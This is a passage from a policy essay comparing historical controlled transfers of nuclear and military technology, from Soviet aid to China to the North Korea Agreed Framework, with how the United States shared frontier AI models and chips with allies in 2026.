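Neither provider could take back what people had learned. Chinese engineers finished the plants that the Soviets had helped to design, and Iranian mechanics maintained a complicated aircraft for decades without the manufacturer's help. Because they no longer had anyone to ask, both groups also worked out how to do things that nobody had taught them.

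When relations break down, a provider keeps much more control over a machine that needs its parts than over a factory that the recipient can run alone. An F-14 uses up parts whenever it flies, so Iran's fleet shrank once it had no regular supplier. Britain's Trident missiles would face a similar problem without American servicing. The Lanzhou plant was also based on foreign equipment, but once Chinese engineers had finished it, they could run it on Chinese uranium, and it became more useful after the Soviets left.

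The embargo on Iran also had to last for decades to be effective, and the United States enforced it inconsistently. It broke the embargo within a few years because it wanted something from Tehran, and it did not destroy its surplus parts until 27 years after the embargo began. The embargo still left Iran with a much weaker air force than the shah had paid for.

A right to demand equipment back, such as Britain and the United States have under AUKUS, would probably not have helped in either case. Iran's revolutionary government was unlikely to return fighters to a country whose diplomats it was holding hostage, and in 2010 it asked for delivery of the eightieth F-14.

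The end of Soviet aid certainly delayed China's bomb, though it did not stop it, but Khrushchev's decision to withhold a sample bomb was probably not the main reason for the delay. Chinese designers had a preliminary theoretical design by March 1963, while Lanzhou did not produce weapon-grade uranium until January 1964. A sample delivered in 1959 might have let some physicists work on other problems, but it would have been of limited use without that uranium. China probably lost more time because the plants were unfinished and the Soviet engineers had left.

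Even a short delay can be useful. Moscow signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty with the United States and Britain in August 1963, fourteen months before China's first nuclear test. If China had tested a bomb with obvious Soviet help during the negotiations, agreement might have been harder to reach. But the delay did not improve Soviet security in the longer run, because China had both atomic and hydrogen bombs by the time the two countries fought in 1969.

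The cut-off also ended Moscow's influence. Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy in Beijing, later called the refusal to deliver the sample a "blunder" because it came too late to stop the Chinese programme and left the Soviets with no leverage. Khrushchev could have done far more damage to the programme in 1957, before work on the plants was well advanced, but he still needed Mao's support then.

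## Controlled transfers offered to adversaries

Soviet aid to China and American arms sales to Iran began while provider and recipient were friends. The United States has also offered controlled transfers to countries it did not trust at the time. In the 1980s Reagan proposed sharing a future missile defence with the Soviet Union. In 1994 President Bill Clinton's administration promised North Korea two power reactors, and Congress changed the law so that countries such as Russia could receive some secret nuclear data. Very little of the technology offered reached the recipients.

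### Reagan's offer to share missile defence

On 23 March 1983 Reagan announced a research programme, soon known as the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), to find ways of destroying ballistic missiles in flight. Soviet leaders feared that it would help the United States to strike first. A defence too weak to stop a full Soviet attack might still have stopped the few missiles that survived an American first strike.

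Reagan thought sharing the defence would remove this fear. Six days after his speech, he told reporters that a future president could give it to the Soviets to prove that neither side needed its missiles any longer. Walter Mondale, his opponent in the 1984 election, objected in a televised debate to giving Moscow such advanced technology. Reagan repeated the offer in November 1985 in Geneva, at his first meeting with the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. According to the Nuclear Museum, Gorbachev did not find the offer credible.

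Reagan set out his conditions for his advisers in June 1986, in guidance that the State Department later published. Both countries could continue their research, and a country ready to test a system would invite the other to watch. Neither would deploy a defence until they had agreed to reduce their ballistic missiles, and deployment would then keep pace with the reductions. Once tests showed that a system worked, its owner would share it. George Shultz, the secretary of state, wanted to "lock in" SDI so that later administrations could not easily cancel it, and Reagan's plan for a treaty suited that aim.

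Reagan's 25 July letter to Gorbachev made a weaker offer than the June guidance. After 1991, a country that wanted to deploy a defence would have to propose a plan for sharing its benefits and eliminating ballistic missiles. If two years of talks produced no agreement, it could deploy anyway on six months' notice. The Soviets could therefore delay deployment by only two and a half years, whereas the June guidance would have let them prevent it by refusing to agree on reductions. A White House staff message about the letter, also published by the State Department, said that SDI was "NOT a bargaining chip".

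Reagan had also moved from offering to share the system to offering to share its "benefits", which could mean several things. The Americans might have handed over the weapons, or kept them and promised to shoot down missiles aimed at the Soviet Union. In the second case, the Soviets would have depended on their main adversary for protection.

The two leaders met again in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. According to the State Department's published record, Reagan offered to sign a treaty committing the United States to share the benefits of its missile defense project as both sides eliminated their ballistic missiles. Gorbachev replied that he could not take this seriously. He said the Americans would not let the Soviets have oil drilling equipment or even milk factories, and that sharing high technology would be "a second American Revolution". Reagan said he would give up the project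 if he thought others would not get the benefits, but Gorbachev doubted that Reagan knew what it contained.

Gorbachev had good reasons not to believe Reagan's promise. Only a few years earlier, Reagan had tried to stop Western companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. A later president and Congress would also have had to keep the promise, long after Reagan left office. A complete defence would have contained sensors and computers with many other military uses, and Soviet engineers who studied it could have learned how to defeat the American version. In December 1987 Congress barred transfers of the programme's technology to the Soviet Union unless the president certified that they were in the national interest and would help to maintain peace.

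Some possible SDI weapons, such as a proposed laser powered by a nuclear explosion, would have faced other legal obstacles. The Atomic Energy Act's mutual defence condition would have barred the United States from giving the Soviets the laser's design, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have barred it from giving them the device. Reagan preferred non-nuclear defences, which would not have faced these obstacles.

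The Soviets also had little use for what Reagan was offering. Gorbachev told him that they did not plan to build a similar defence and would respond to SDI in another way. He wanted ten years of strict compliance with the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, and he wanted SDI research confined to the laboratory during that time.

At the last session in Reykjavik, Reagan presented a draft under which both countries would stay in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty for ten years and eliminate their offensive ballistic missiles by the end of 1996, after which either could deploy a defence. The draft, as read out in the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), did not require either country to share its defence. Gorbachev demanded that testing be confined to the "laboratory", Reagan would not accept the word,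 and the talks ended without an agreement. Gorbachev could have checked compliance with his demand, since Soviet radars and satellites could watch for tests in space, but nobody in 1986 could verify what an American president would share ten years later.

The United States never built the defence that Reagan imagined, so it never had to decide whether to keep his promise to share it. The record provides good evidence of how an adversary saw the offer, but little evidence of how sharing would have worked.

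### The reactors promised to North Korea

In 1994 North Korea had a working reactor at Yongbyon that produced 5 megawatts of electricity. It was also building two reactors, of 50 and 200 megawatts, and a reprocessing plant to extract plutonium from used fuel. The United States had considered bombing Yongbyon, and North Korea had threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 21 October 1994 the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. Under it, North Korea would freeze and eventually dismantle these facilities in exchange for two light-water reactors of about 1,000 megawatts each.

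The type of reactor was itself a form of control because it was harder to misuse. North Korea's own reactors were well suited to making plutonium for weapons, and they used graphite and natural uranium, which the country could supply itself. A light-water reactor also produces plutonium, but it runs on enriched uranium, which North Korea would have had to import, giving the suppliers continuing leverage. Its operators must also shut it down to remove fuel, so inspectors can more easily notice anything unusual.

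| Stage | North Korea's part | The other side's part |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | Freeze its reactors and reprocessing plant under inspection | Deliver heavy oil for heating and electricity, and begin the reactor project |
| After much of the project was complete | Satisfy inspectors that it had accounted for all its nuclear material | Hold back the key nuclear components |
| After the inspectors were satisfied | Begin to give up its used reactor fuel | Deliver the key components |
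| As the new reactors neared completion | Dismantle the old facilities | Finish the reactors |

The middle stages mattered most to the Americans. The agreement's text, published by NTI (2021), required North Korea to come into "full compliance" with its inspection agreement before the key components arrived. This meant taking every step the IAEA considered necessary to check its original declaration. The inspectors suspected North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted. If it refused to comply, it would have concrete buildings and ordinary equipment but no working reactor.

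American law was a second barrier, even though South Korea was to build the reactors, because they would use a design derived from an American one and some American parts. Any significant export of American reactors, critical parts or fuel requires a formal agreement under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, and Congress can review that agreement, as the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2026) explains.

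North Korea also wanted assurances. In *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances* (1994), Clinton promised to use "the full powers of my office" to arrange financing and construction. Like Britain in 1943, North Korea had a president's promise that did not bind Congress. Less than three weeks later, the Republicans, many of whom disliked the deal, won control of both houses.

### Delays and the enrichment dispute

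In 1995 the United States, South Korea and Japan set up the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO) to carry out the project. The contract for the reactors was due within six months of the Agreed Framework but took nearly fourteen, partly because North Korea did not want a South Korean model. South Korea held up work after a North Korean submarine ran aground on its coast in September 1996. Workers broke ground in August 1997. A year later North Korea fired a long-range missile over Japan, and Japan temporarily suspended its support for the project. North Korea then withdrew many of its labourers over a wage dispute, and KEDO brought in workers from Uzbekistan.

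The Americans were late as well. They had promised 500,000 tons of oil a year from 1996, but Congress was reluctant to pay for it and shipments often arrived behind schedule. The United States did not substantially ease its trade sanctions until 2000. The first reactor was due in 2003, but KEDO did not pour the first concrete for a reactor building until August 2002. By then the reactor was unlikely to operate before 2008, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*.

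The order of steps also created an unsolved problem. The IAEA expected its investigation to take three or four years, even with full cooperation. The Americans therefore wanted it to start early, but North Korea insisted that it owed nothing until the project was further along. If North Korea had waited to cooperate until the key components were ready to ship, the building site might have stood idle for years.

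In October 2002 James Kelly, an American diplomat, told officials in Pyongyang that the United States knew of a secret programme to enrich uranium. The Americans said a senior North Korean, Kang Sok Ju, admitted it. North Korea later denied this and said he had only claimed a right to have nuclear weapons. The freeze under the Agreed Framework covered the graphite reactors and related plants, and did not mention enrichment. But in the same agreement North Korea had promised to carry out a 1992 declaration with South Korea, which banned enrichment plants.

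KEDO decided in November to stop the oil shipments. In December North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It restarted the small reactor and said it had extracted plutonium from about 8,000 used fuel rods, which had remained in the country throughout the freeze.

KEDO suspended construction at the end of 2003, withdrew its last workers in January 2006 and formally ended the project that May. About a third of the work was complete. KEDO had spent roughly $1.5 billion of an expected $4.6 billion, most of it from South Korea and much of the rest from Japan. The United States had separately contributed about $400 million, largely for oil. North Korea kept the unfinished buildings and the vehicles and construction machinery that it would not let KEDO remove. The nuclear fuel and the main reactor components never arrived,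 and South Korea's electricity company took over the equipment that factories had already started making.

### Whether the deal failed or the parties abandoned it

One explanation for the collapse is that North Korea cheated by accepting oil and a building site in exchange for stopping one route to the bomb while secretly starting on another. Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's former president, later wrote that the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had supplied North Korea with centrifuges, which enrich uranium. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists an enrichment plant with about 2,000 centrifuges. Such a plant would have been hard to build without years of earlier work.

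Defenders of the agreement reply that the freeze worked at the sites it covered, and that Washington needlessly abandoned it. Inspectors monitored Yongbyon for eight years, and North Korea produced no new plutonium there in that time. The two larger reactors could have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year, but North Korea never finished them. The material for its first nuclear test, in October 2006, almost certainly came from the plutonium programme that the agreement had stopped. In 2007 American intelligence officials said they had only moderate confidence that North Korea was still pursuing a uranium enrichment programme.

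Both accounts are partly right, because they concern different routes to a bomb. North Korea very probably broke its promise on enrichment, but in 2002 the enrichment programme was a more distant danger than the used fuel at Yongbyon. The United States ended the oil deliveries without a replacement for the freeze. This punished a breach whose effects might take years to appear, and gave North Korea an excuse to make plutonium within months. Keeping the deal unchanged would also have been a problem, because it would have rewarded a country that was developing another source of weapon material.

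The freeze also left North Korea with whatever it had made before 1994. American intelligence agencies thought it had probably built at least one nuclear weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). The inspections that might have settled the question were supposed to happen before the key components were delivered, but the project never reached that stage.

Holding back the components protected the suppliers. It was less effective at changing North Korea's behaviour, because North Korea had kept its old reactor intact and its used fuel in storage nearby, and could return to making plutonium much faster than KEDO could have finished a power station.

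### Secret data for verification

On 5 October 1994, about two weeks before the Agreed Framework, Congress added section 144d to the Atomic Energy Act. The provision, printed with the U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data*, allows the president to share Restricted Data with another nation to account for nuclear material, control and account for weapons, verify a treaty, or set international standards for what should stay secret. It also allows the Defense Department to share related military information that the government classifies separately.

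The president must find that the exchange will promote the security interests of both countries without unreasonable risk to them, and the two governments must sign a formal agreement first. The recipient does not have to contribute to a common defence or have made progress on weapons. Safety is not one of the four purposes. A president could arguably treat locks against unauthorised use as part of "control", but the section does not clearly permit sharing secret designs that make an accidental explosion less likely.

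Verification needs such an exception because a close inspection of a warhead can reveal its design. David Hafemeister's *US nuclear security cooperation with Russia and transparency* describes an American experiment in the late 1960s in which inspectors watched workers take apart 40 real warheads and 32 fakes. Nobody tried to hide anything, and the study concluded that inspectors would learn secrets. In 1989 Soviet and American scientists measured radiation from a Soviet warhead on the cruiser *Slava*. Even from outside, they could tell that its uranium had been in a reactor before enrichment.

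### What Russia and the United States exchanged

After the Soviet Union collapsed, US officials wanted to know how many warheads and how much weapon material Russia had, and whether it was securing both and dismantling the warheads. In March 1994 the two countries' energy ministers agreed to inspect each other's material from dismantled weapons by the end of the year. In September Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to exchange data on their stockpiles by the same deadline. Bunn (2000), in *The Next Wave*, reported that neither the inspections nor the exchanges had taken place.

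The two presidents tried again in May 1995. Their *Joint Statement on the Transparency and Irreversibility* (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1995) promised regular exchanges of detailed data on warheads and material, and monitoring of storage sites. It also called for an agreement of the kind section 144d requires to protect the information, and ruled out any exchange until those protections were in force.

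Russia broke off the talks in late 1995. Soon afterwards, American officials complained that the two sides had made no progress on the protection agreement, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Delays Nuclear Weapons Accords*. No such agreement with Russia is publicly known to have taken effect since, so the exception Congress created appears never to have been used for Russia.

Bunn, a Harvard specialist in nuclear security, blamed both governments. Russia had a long tradition of secrecy, and many American officials did not want Russians inside their own facilities. The Americans sometimes demanded inspections in exchange for aid but offered none of their own, an approach he called "pay-per-view." They also gave Russian officials little reason to take the political risk of opening secret sites. His explanation fits the sequence of events, but he wanted a more ambitious American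 policy and may have been too confident that better incentives would have overcome Russian secrecy.

A purchase of Russian uranium gives his view some support. In 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from Russian weapons, which Russia would first dilute for use in power stations. By the end of 2002 Russia had processed 171 tonnes and received about $2.5 billion. Hafemeister reported that an advance payment of $100 million helped the Americans get better access to the Russian plants, with up to 24 inspections a year. Russia accepted intrusive monitoring when it came with a large and regular income, although the monitors were tracking uranium and did not need to see inside a warhead.

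On 16 December 1994 the United States and Russia also signed an agreement on warhead safety and security that let them discuss warheads without using section 144d (*Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America*, 1994). It allowed them to exchange only unclassified technical information, which they could still mark as sensitive. The recipient could use the information only for the purposes of the agreement and needed the provider's consent to pass it to a third party. Either country could leave on six months' notice, but sensitive information would remain protected afterwards.

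These terms resemble those between Britain and the United States, although the information was far less valuable. Experts were also to examine what had already been published about warhead design and recommend criteria for future publications, which is an unusual subject for an agreement between allies, let alone former enemies. Both countries wanted to keep such knowledge from everyone else, so they had a reason to cooperate even where they did not trust each other.

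### Checking a secret without sharing it

Scientists from American and Russian weapons laboratories kept working together after the official talks stopped. According to Hafemeister, they carried out more than 50 contracts on ways to monitor warhead dismantling. Bunn called this work perhaps the most promising of the joint efforts to make the stockpiles more open. The scientists faced less political attention and shared an interest in the technical problems.

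Much of their work concerned information barriers, which let an inspector check a fact about a secret object without seeing the underlying measurement. A detector measures the radiation from a closed container, a computer behind the barrier compares the result with an agreed standard, and the inspector sees only whether the object passes. In joint trials, the scientists measured the radiation from classified objects without releasing classified information. Hafemeister thought that data collected this way might not require a formal agreement under the Act.

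As with the advice to France, a series of yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot, so the two sides need to agree on the questions in advance and prevent inspectors from changing them in response to earlier answers. Both sides also need to trust the equipment. The country that owns the warhead will worry that the device secretly records the measurement, while the inspectors will worry that it has been altered to pass a fake warhead.

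An information barrier lets an adversary confirm one fact about an object that the owner keeps, whereas Australia receives the sealed reactors themselves. This makes the transfer much safer, but much less useful to a recipient that wants a new capability.

### Comparing the three offers

The offers differed in how much damage the recipient could have done by breaking its word. A country with a working missile defence and a hidden stock of missiles might have been able to attack without fearing retaliation. North Korea could have tried to extract plutonium from its new reactors, but it would have risked losing its fuel supply. Russia already knew how to make warheads, so data for counting them would have given it little help, but the data might have exposed weaknesses in American security or design.

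The offers also differed in when each side would benefit. The Soviets would have had to accept SDI testing years before receiving any protection from it. North Korea received oil from the beginning, while the Americans got an immediate freeze and kept the most sensitive components. This gave both countries a reason to continue, which is probably why the Agreed Framework lasted eight years despite many missed deadlines. The data exchange with Russia clearly benefited the Americans but offered very little to the Russian officials who would have had to open their files.

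Section 144d went furthest in removing legal barriers but had the smallest visible effect. Legal permission for a transfer doesn't give a rival a reason to accept it. The oil gave North Korea such a reason, but it was also the easiest part of the deal for the Americans to stop. Once they stopped it, North Korea had little left to lose by restarting its reactor.

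## How frontier AI is shared with allies today

Britain and Australia have treaties setting out what nuclear technology the United States may send them and what they may do with it. No ally is publicly known to have anything similar for AI. Most allied governments get the best American models by paying a company for a service, as any large customer would. In 2026 the U.S. government began to intervene in who received the newest models, and British users or testers lost access twice within four months.

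### What an ally can receive

| Form of access | What the ally can do | How the provider can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Use through a company's servers | Ask the model questions and give it tasks, within the company's rules | The company can switch it off within hours |
| Testing before release | Study the model's abilities and safeguards | The company can decline to submit the next model |
| A model on machines the ally's government controls | Use it on secret documents | The provider can withhold updates, but the installed copy may keep working |
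| Advanced chips and data centres | Train or run any model | Washington can refuse further exports |
| Possession of the weights | Run, alter and copy the model | It cannot |

As Just Security points out, an adversary can benefit from a model without holding its weights. A customer using the model on the company's servers could try to get dangerous answers from it, such as code for guiding a missile. Keeping the weights at home therefore does not stop an ally, or a spy with an ally's password, from passing on the model's output.

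Governments are reluctant to send their secrets to a company's ordinary servers, so some pay for a separate system. In November 2025 NATO's communications agency announced a contract for Google to supply a NATO training centre with computers cut off from the internet. Google offers its Gemini models on such systems. The customer keeps the machine in its own building, but the supplier encrypts the model's weights to make them hard to copy.

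No allied government is publicly known to hold the weights of the most capable American models. Allies do hold the weights of models that companies publish for anyone to download, including two that OpenAI released in August 2025, but companies generally don't publish the weights of their best models. France also has its own developer, Mistral, though its models trail the leading American ones.

### Claude Mythos and the suspension of Fable 5

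In April 2026 the American company Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. About 50 had access, including operators of critical infrastructure and the National Security Agency, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. Anthropic wanted to add roughly 70 companies, but the White House refused. Officials worried about security and feared that Anthropic had too few computers to serve more customers without slowing the government's own use. As with the submarines for Australia, the American government put its own needs first when supplies were short.

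On 9 June Anthropic launched two successors. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 was for selected partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. American export law has long treated showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a kind of export.

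The order, written to keep the models from other countries, allowed Americans to continue using them, but Anthropic switched them off for everyone. The Council on Foreign Relations considered it nearly impossible to quickly separate American from foreign users of such a widely distributed product. Some of the people who maintained the models were also foreigners.

The reasons for the order are still disputed. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company said the demonstration it saw found only a few minor, already known weaknesses, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Amazon's researchers had found vulnerabilities in the model, and Amazon's chief executive was in contact with the government before the order, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after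 sweeping U.S. order*.

Other explanations concern onward transfer. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions a claim that Anthropic shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026) reports that officials also feared a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. If either account is right, the order had more in common with earlier controls on nuclear secrets than the jailbreak story suggests. But the government's letter gave no details, and Rozenshtein, an American law professor, criticised it for setting no standard and relying on contested facts. Anthropic was also in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, which makes it harder to know how much the security concern mattered.

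Allies got no special treatment. A source close to Trump said there was "zero chance" of an exemption for Britain (Stan, 2026, *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption*). Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) described the same refusal to the whole G7. It is less clear whether Britain formally asked, since the prime minister's spokesman denied that it had, according to vc.ru's *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable* (2026), a Russian summary of the British and American reports.

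After two weeks of daily talks, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. Foreign users had to wait until the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. MeriTalk reported that Fable 5 would be available worldwide from 1 July.

The suspension did little practical damage, because customers had used Fable 5 for only three days and Anthropic's older models kept working. It was still the fastest cut-off of any transfer described here, because a model on a company's servers stops working for customers as soon as the company turns it off. Iran's F-14s flew for decades after the Americans stopped sending parts, and Britain's Trident missiles would probably last for at least months without American support.

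### An unpublished rule for new models

The order surprised the industry partly because Trump had promised something milder ten days earlier. His executive order of 2 June invited companies to submit their most advanced models for a government review of up to 30 days before release. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that this earlier order expressly did not require a licence. According to Paul, Weiss, another law firm, the government would decide which models to cover using tests that it might keep secret. Developers would then work with the government and "select trusted partners".

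*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that the U.S. government sees such a model before any partner does. The arrangement is supposed to be voluntary, but a company might hesitate to refuse after seeing Anthropic lose its two best products overnight.

By July the administration was choosing which companies could use the newest models, according to two people quoted in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report. Until then the developers had chosen for themselves, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar programme called Daybreak. OpenAI had also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. But a White House official told CNBC that the government did not give approval for private companies' releases.

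The administration reportedly completed its rules in early August but did not publish them. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) called them "voluntary" in name only. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported that companies were competing to become trusted partners although nobody outside the administration understood how the programme worked. A month later, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed, among other unknowns, whether the rules prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

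An ally today is in a worse position than France was in 1960. The Atomic Energy Act's conditions were vague, but a French official could read them and ask what more France needed to do. An allied government today cannot find out what would make it a trusted partner, or whether any foreign state can become one.

### Britain's testers

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, tests new models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, often before their release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities. The institute has no legal power to make a company submit a model, so it relies on voluntary agreements. Anthropic had the institute test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's June launch.

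On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, with weaker safeguards, only to approved American organisations. It was the first time Anthropic had not let the institute test a model before release, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked for this, but nobody confirmed it. Anthropic said it was working with the U.S. government to widen access at home and abroad. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model, shortly before releasing it that month.

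Later in September, the White House reportedly asked both companies to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. In October, Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. British ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access in general.

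Narayan was confident that testing would continue, but he also said that a country reliant on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome," according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. British ministers are usually less candid about Trident.

| Model | Who had early or restricted access | Position of allies | Who decided |
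|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | About 50 organisations | The White House blocked a wider release | Anthropic, then the White House |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | Selected partners | Cut off for 18 days, and restored after American users | The Commerce Department |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | Approved American organisations | British testers left out before release | Anthropic, possibly at Washington's request |
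| GPT-6 Astra (September) | Testers, including Britain's institute | Britain tested it before release | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon (autumn) | Testers, including Britain's institute | Britain was testing it in October | Google, working with both governments |

The institute's testing access also does not extend to British companies. The institute can warn ministers about what a model could do to British networks, but British banks and power companies need to be customers to use the model to find their own weaknesses before attackers do. The most capable cyber models have gone mainly to American organisations.

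In return, Britain gives the American laboratories a second group of government experts to look for faults in their models, much as American weapon designers value a separate group of British scientists. But American agencies and non-profit organisations can do similar work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri therefore suggest that the institute concentrate on fields where it has fewer competitors, such as methods for verifying AI agreements.

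### Chips and data centres abroad

The United States has older and more detailed rules for advanced chips. In January 2025, in the last week of Joe Biden's presidency, the Commerce Department published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which divided the world into three groups:

- Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Japan, Australia and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips almost freely.
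- Most other countries could each buy about 50,000 advanced chips by the end of 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved companies. A country could double its limit by signing an agreement with Washington on security.
- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy none.

The rule also covered the weights of the most powerful unpublished models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Companies based in the eighteen favoured places could receive these weights without a separate licence, but companies elsewhere could expect to be refused one. The rule did not restrict using a model over a network. The June 2026 order against Anthropic was much broader, because it stopped foreigners from using models whose weights had never left the company.

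The three groups did not match America's alliances. Poland and Portugal, both NATO members, were in the middle group, along with Israel. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule. It argued that the rule would hold back American companies and had insulted dozens of countries by giving them second-class status.

The administration then negotiated with countries one at a time. During Trump's visit to the Gulf that month, the United Arab Emirates agreed to host a huge data centre complex in Abu Dhabi, with American companies running much of it. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, if they met strict security and reporting requirements. Neither country had been in Biden's top group. A July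 2025 executive order also created a programme to promote exports of complete packages of American chips, models and software.

Separate deals let Washington tailor its terms to each buyer, but they make it harder for allies to know what to expect. Buyers can also still let others use their chips without moving them, by renting them out over the internet. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, supplied computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia and is also suspected of diverting chips to China.

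On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted such remote use. It also required extra licences to export AI technology to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which it said posed an "unacceptable risk of diversion", according to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports*. Thailand is a formal American ally. The department judged friendly countries by whether technology was likely to leak from them, as the Defense Science Board had recommended fifty years earlier.

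The same month, the United States and its partners in Pax Silica, an American initiative to protect AI supply chains, promised stronger safeguards against the theft and illicit transfer of sensitive AI technology. Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect* reports that they will set up working groups on weak points in their supply chains. The pledge gives allies a shared duty to prevent onward transfer, but no right to any particular chip or model in return.

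### AI work under AUKUS

The second part of AUKUS, usually called Pillar Two, is for sharing military technology other than submarines, including AI. In April 2023 Australia, Britain and the United States flew drones together over Upavon, in southern England, using AI to identify military targets on the ground. They exchanged AI models and retrained them during flight. In December 2023 they announced plans to use common AI software on their maritime patrol aircraft, so that each could process data from the others' sonar buoys.

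The Upavon trial is the clearest public example of allied governments exchanging working AI models. The models were small and built for a narrow task, and a government could share one without giving away much else. Mythos is far more general and belongs to a company. The trial shows that allies can exchange models when they have a common military purpose, but it gives little indication of whether Washington would share the weights of a leading commercial model.

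The partners have also made such exchanges easier. Since September 2024, approved organisations in Britain and Australia have been able to receive many items covered by ITAR, the American arms export rules, without a separate licence. The exemption excludes listed technologies, and recipients may not pass items on to unapproved users. It applies to military technology, so it did not protect either country when the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5.

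### Allied complaints and responses

Key (2026), in *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*, compared the June order with Britain's dependence on the United States for Trident. She thought AI could be worse, because Britain might be shut out entirely from a technology that banks, hospitals and ministries might already rely on. Her comparison is fair, although Britain has an agreement with treaty status for its missiles and can fire those it holds without American help. But a British company can switch AI models far more easily than the Royal Navy can switch missiles.

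Aidan Gomez, a founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the order "a massive wake-up call" for anyone who had hoped Washington would not use such leverage. He sells an alternative to American models, so he had a commercial reason to say so. The European Commission said security was a common problem and measures should not discriminate against partners. The British Cabinet Office ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, citing the Financial Times.

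Some Americans agree with the complaints. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, said the administration had been wrong to withhold Mythos from the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. She wants Australia to have priority access to the best American models. War on the Rocks argued that each unpredictable interruption gives foreign companies and governments a reason to adopt Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as good. The availability of these models limits American leverage in a way that did not apply to Polaris, because Britain could not have bought a similar missile from a rival.

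Allied governments have mostly tried to become more useful to the United States rather than do without it. Australia has announced its own AI safety institute. Anthropic is considering Australia as one of several places for a second group of data centres to train its models, according to Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*. If it chose Australia, model weights would be stored there, but on Anthropic's machines. In late November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, offered other countries the AI Security Institute's expertise and promised to seek an international agreement on AI safety during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

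Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* predicts that allies will get broad access to models just below the best and selective access to the best, on terms that vary by country. Events in 2026 fit this prediction well. The article adds that American leverage will last only while the gap between the two levels of model is large and allies find the terms credible.

### Proposals that copy nuclear agreements

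A few writers have proposed replacing this system with one based on nuclear precedents. In his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested forming two groups of countries. Democracies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea would be in the inner group, which would develop the most advanced AI together under something like the Quebec Agreement. Countries in the outer group would receive peaceful benefits and a promise that the inner group would not use AI to attack them. In return, they would not build the most advanced AI themselves and would accept limits on dangerous uses.

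*Chips for Peace* (2024), by Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who has worked at OpenAI, proposes a group of countries that would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and work together to stop non-members from undermining these rules. The members' control over the supply of advanced chips would give other countries a reason to join. The paper is named after Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology.

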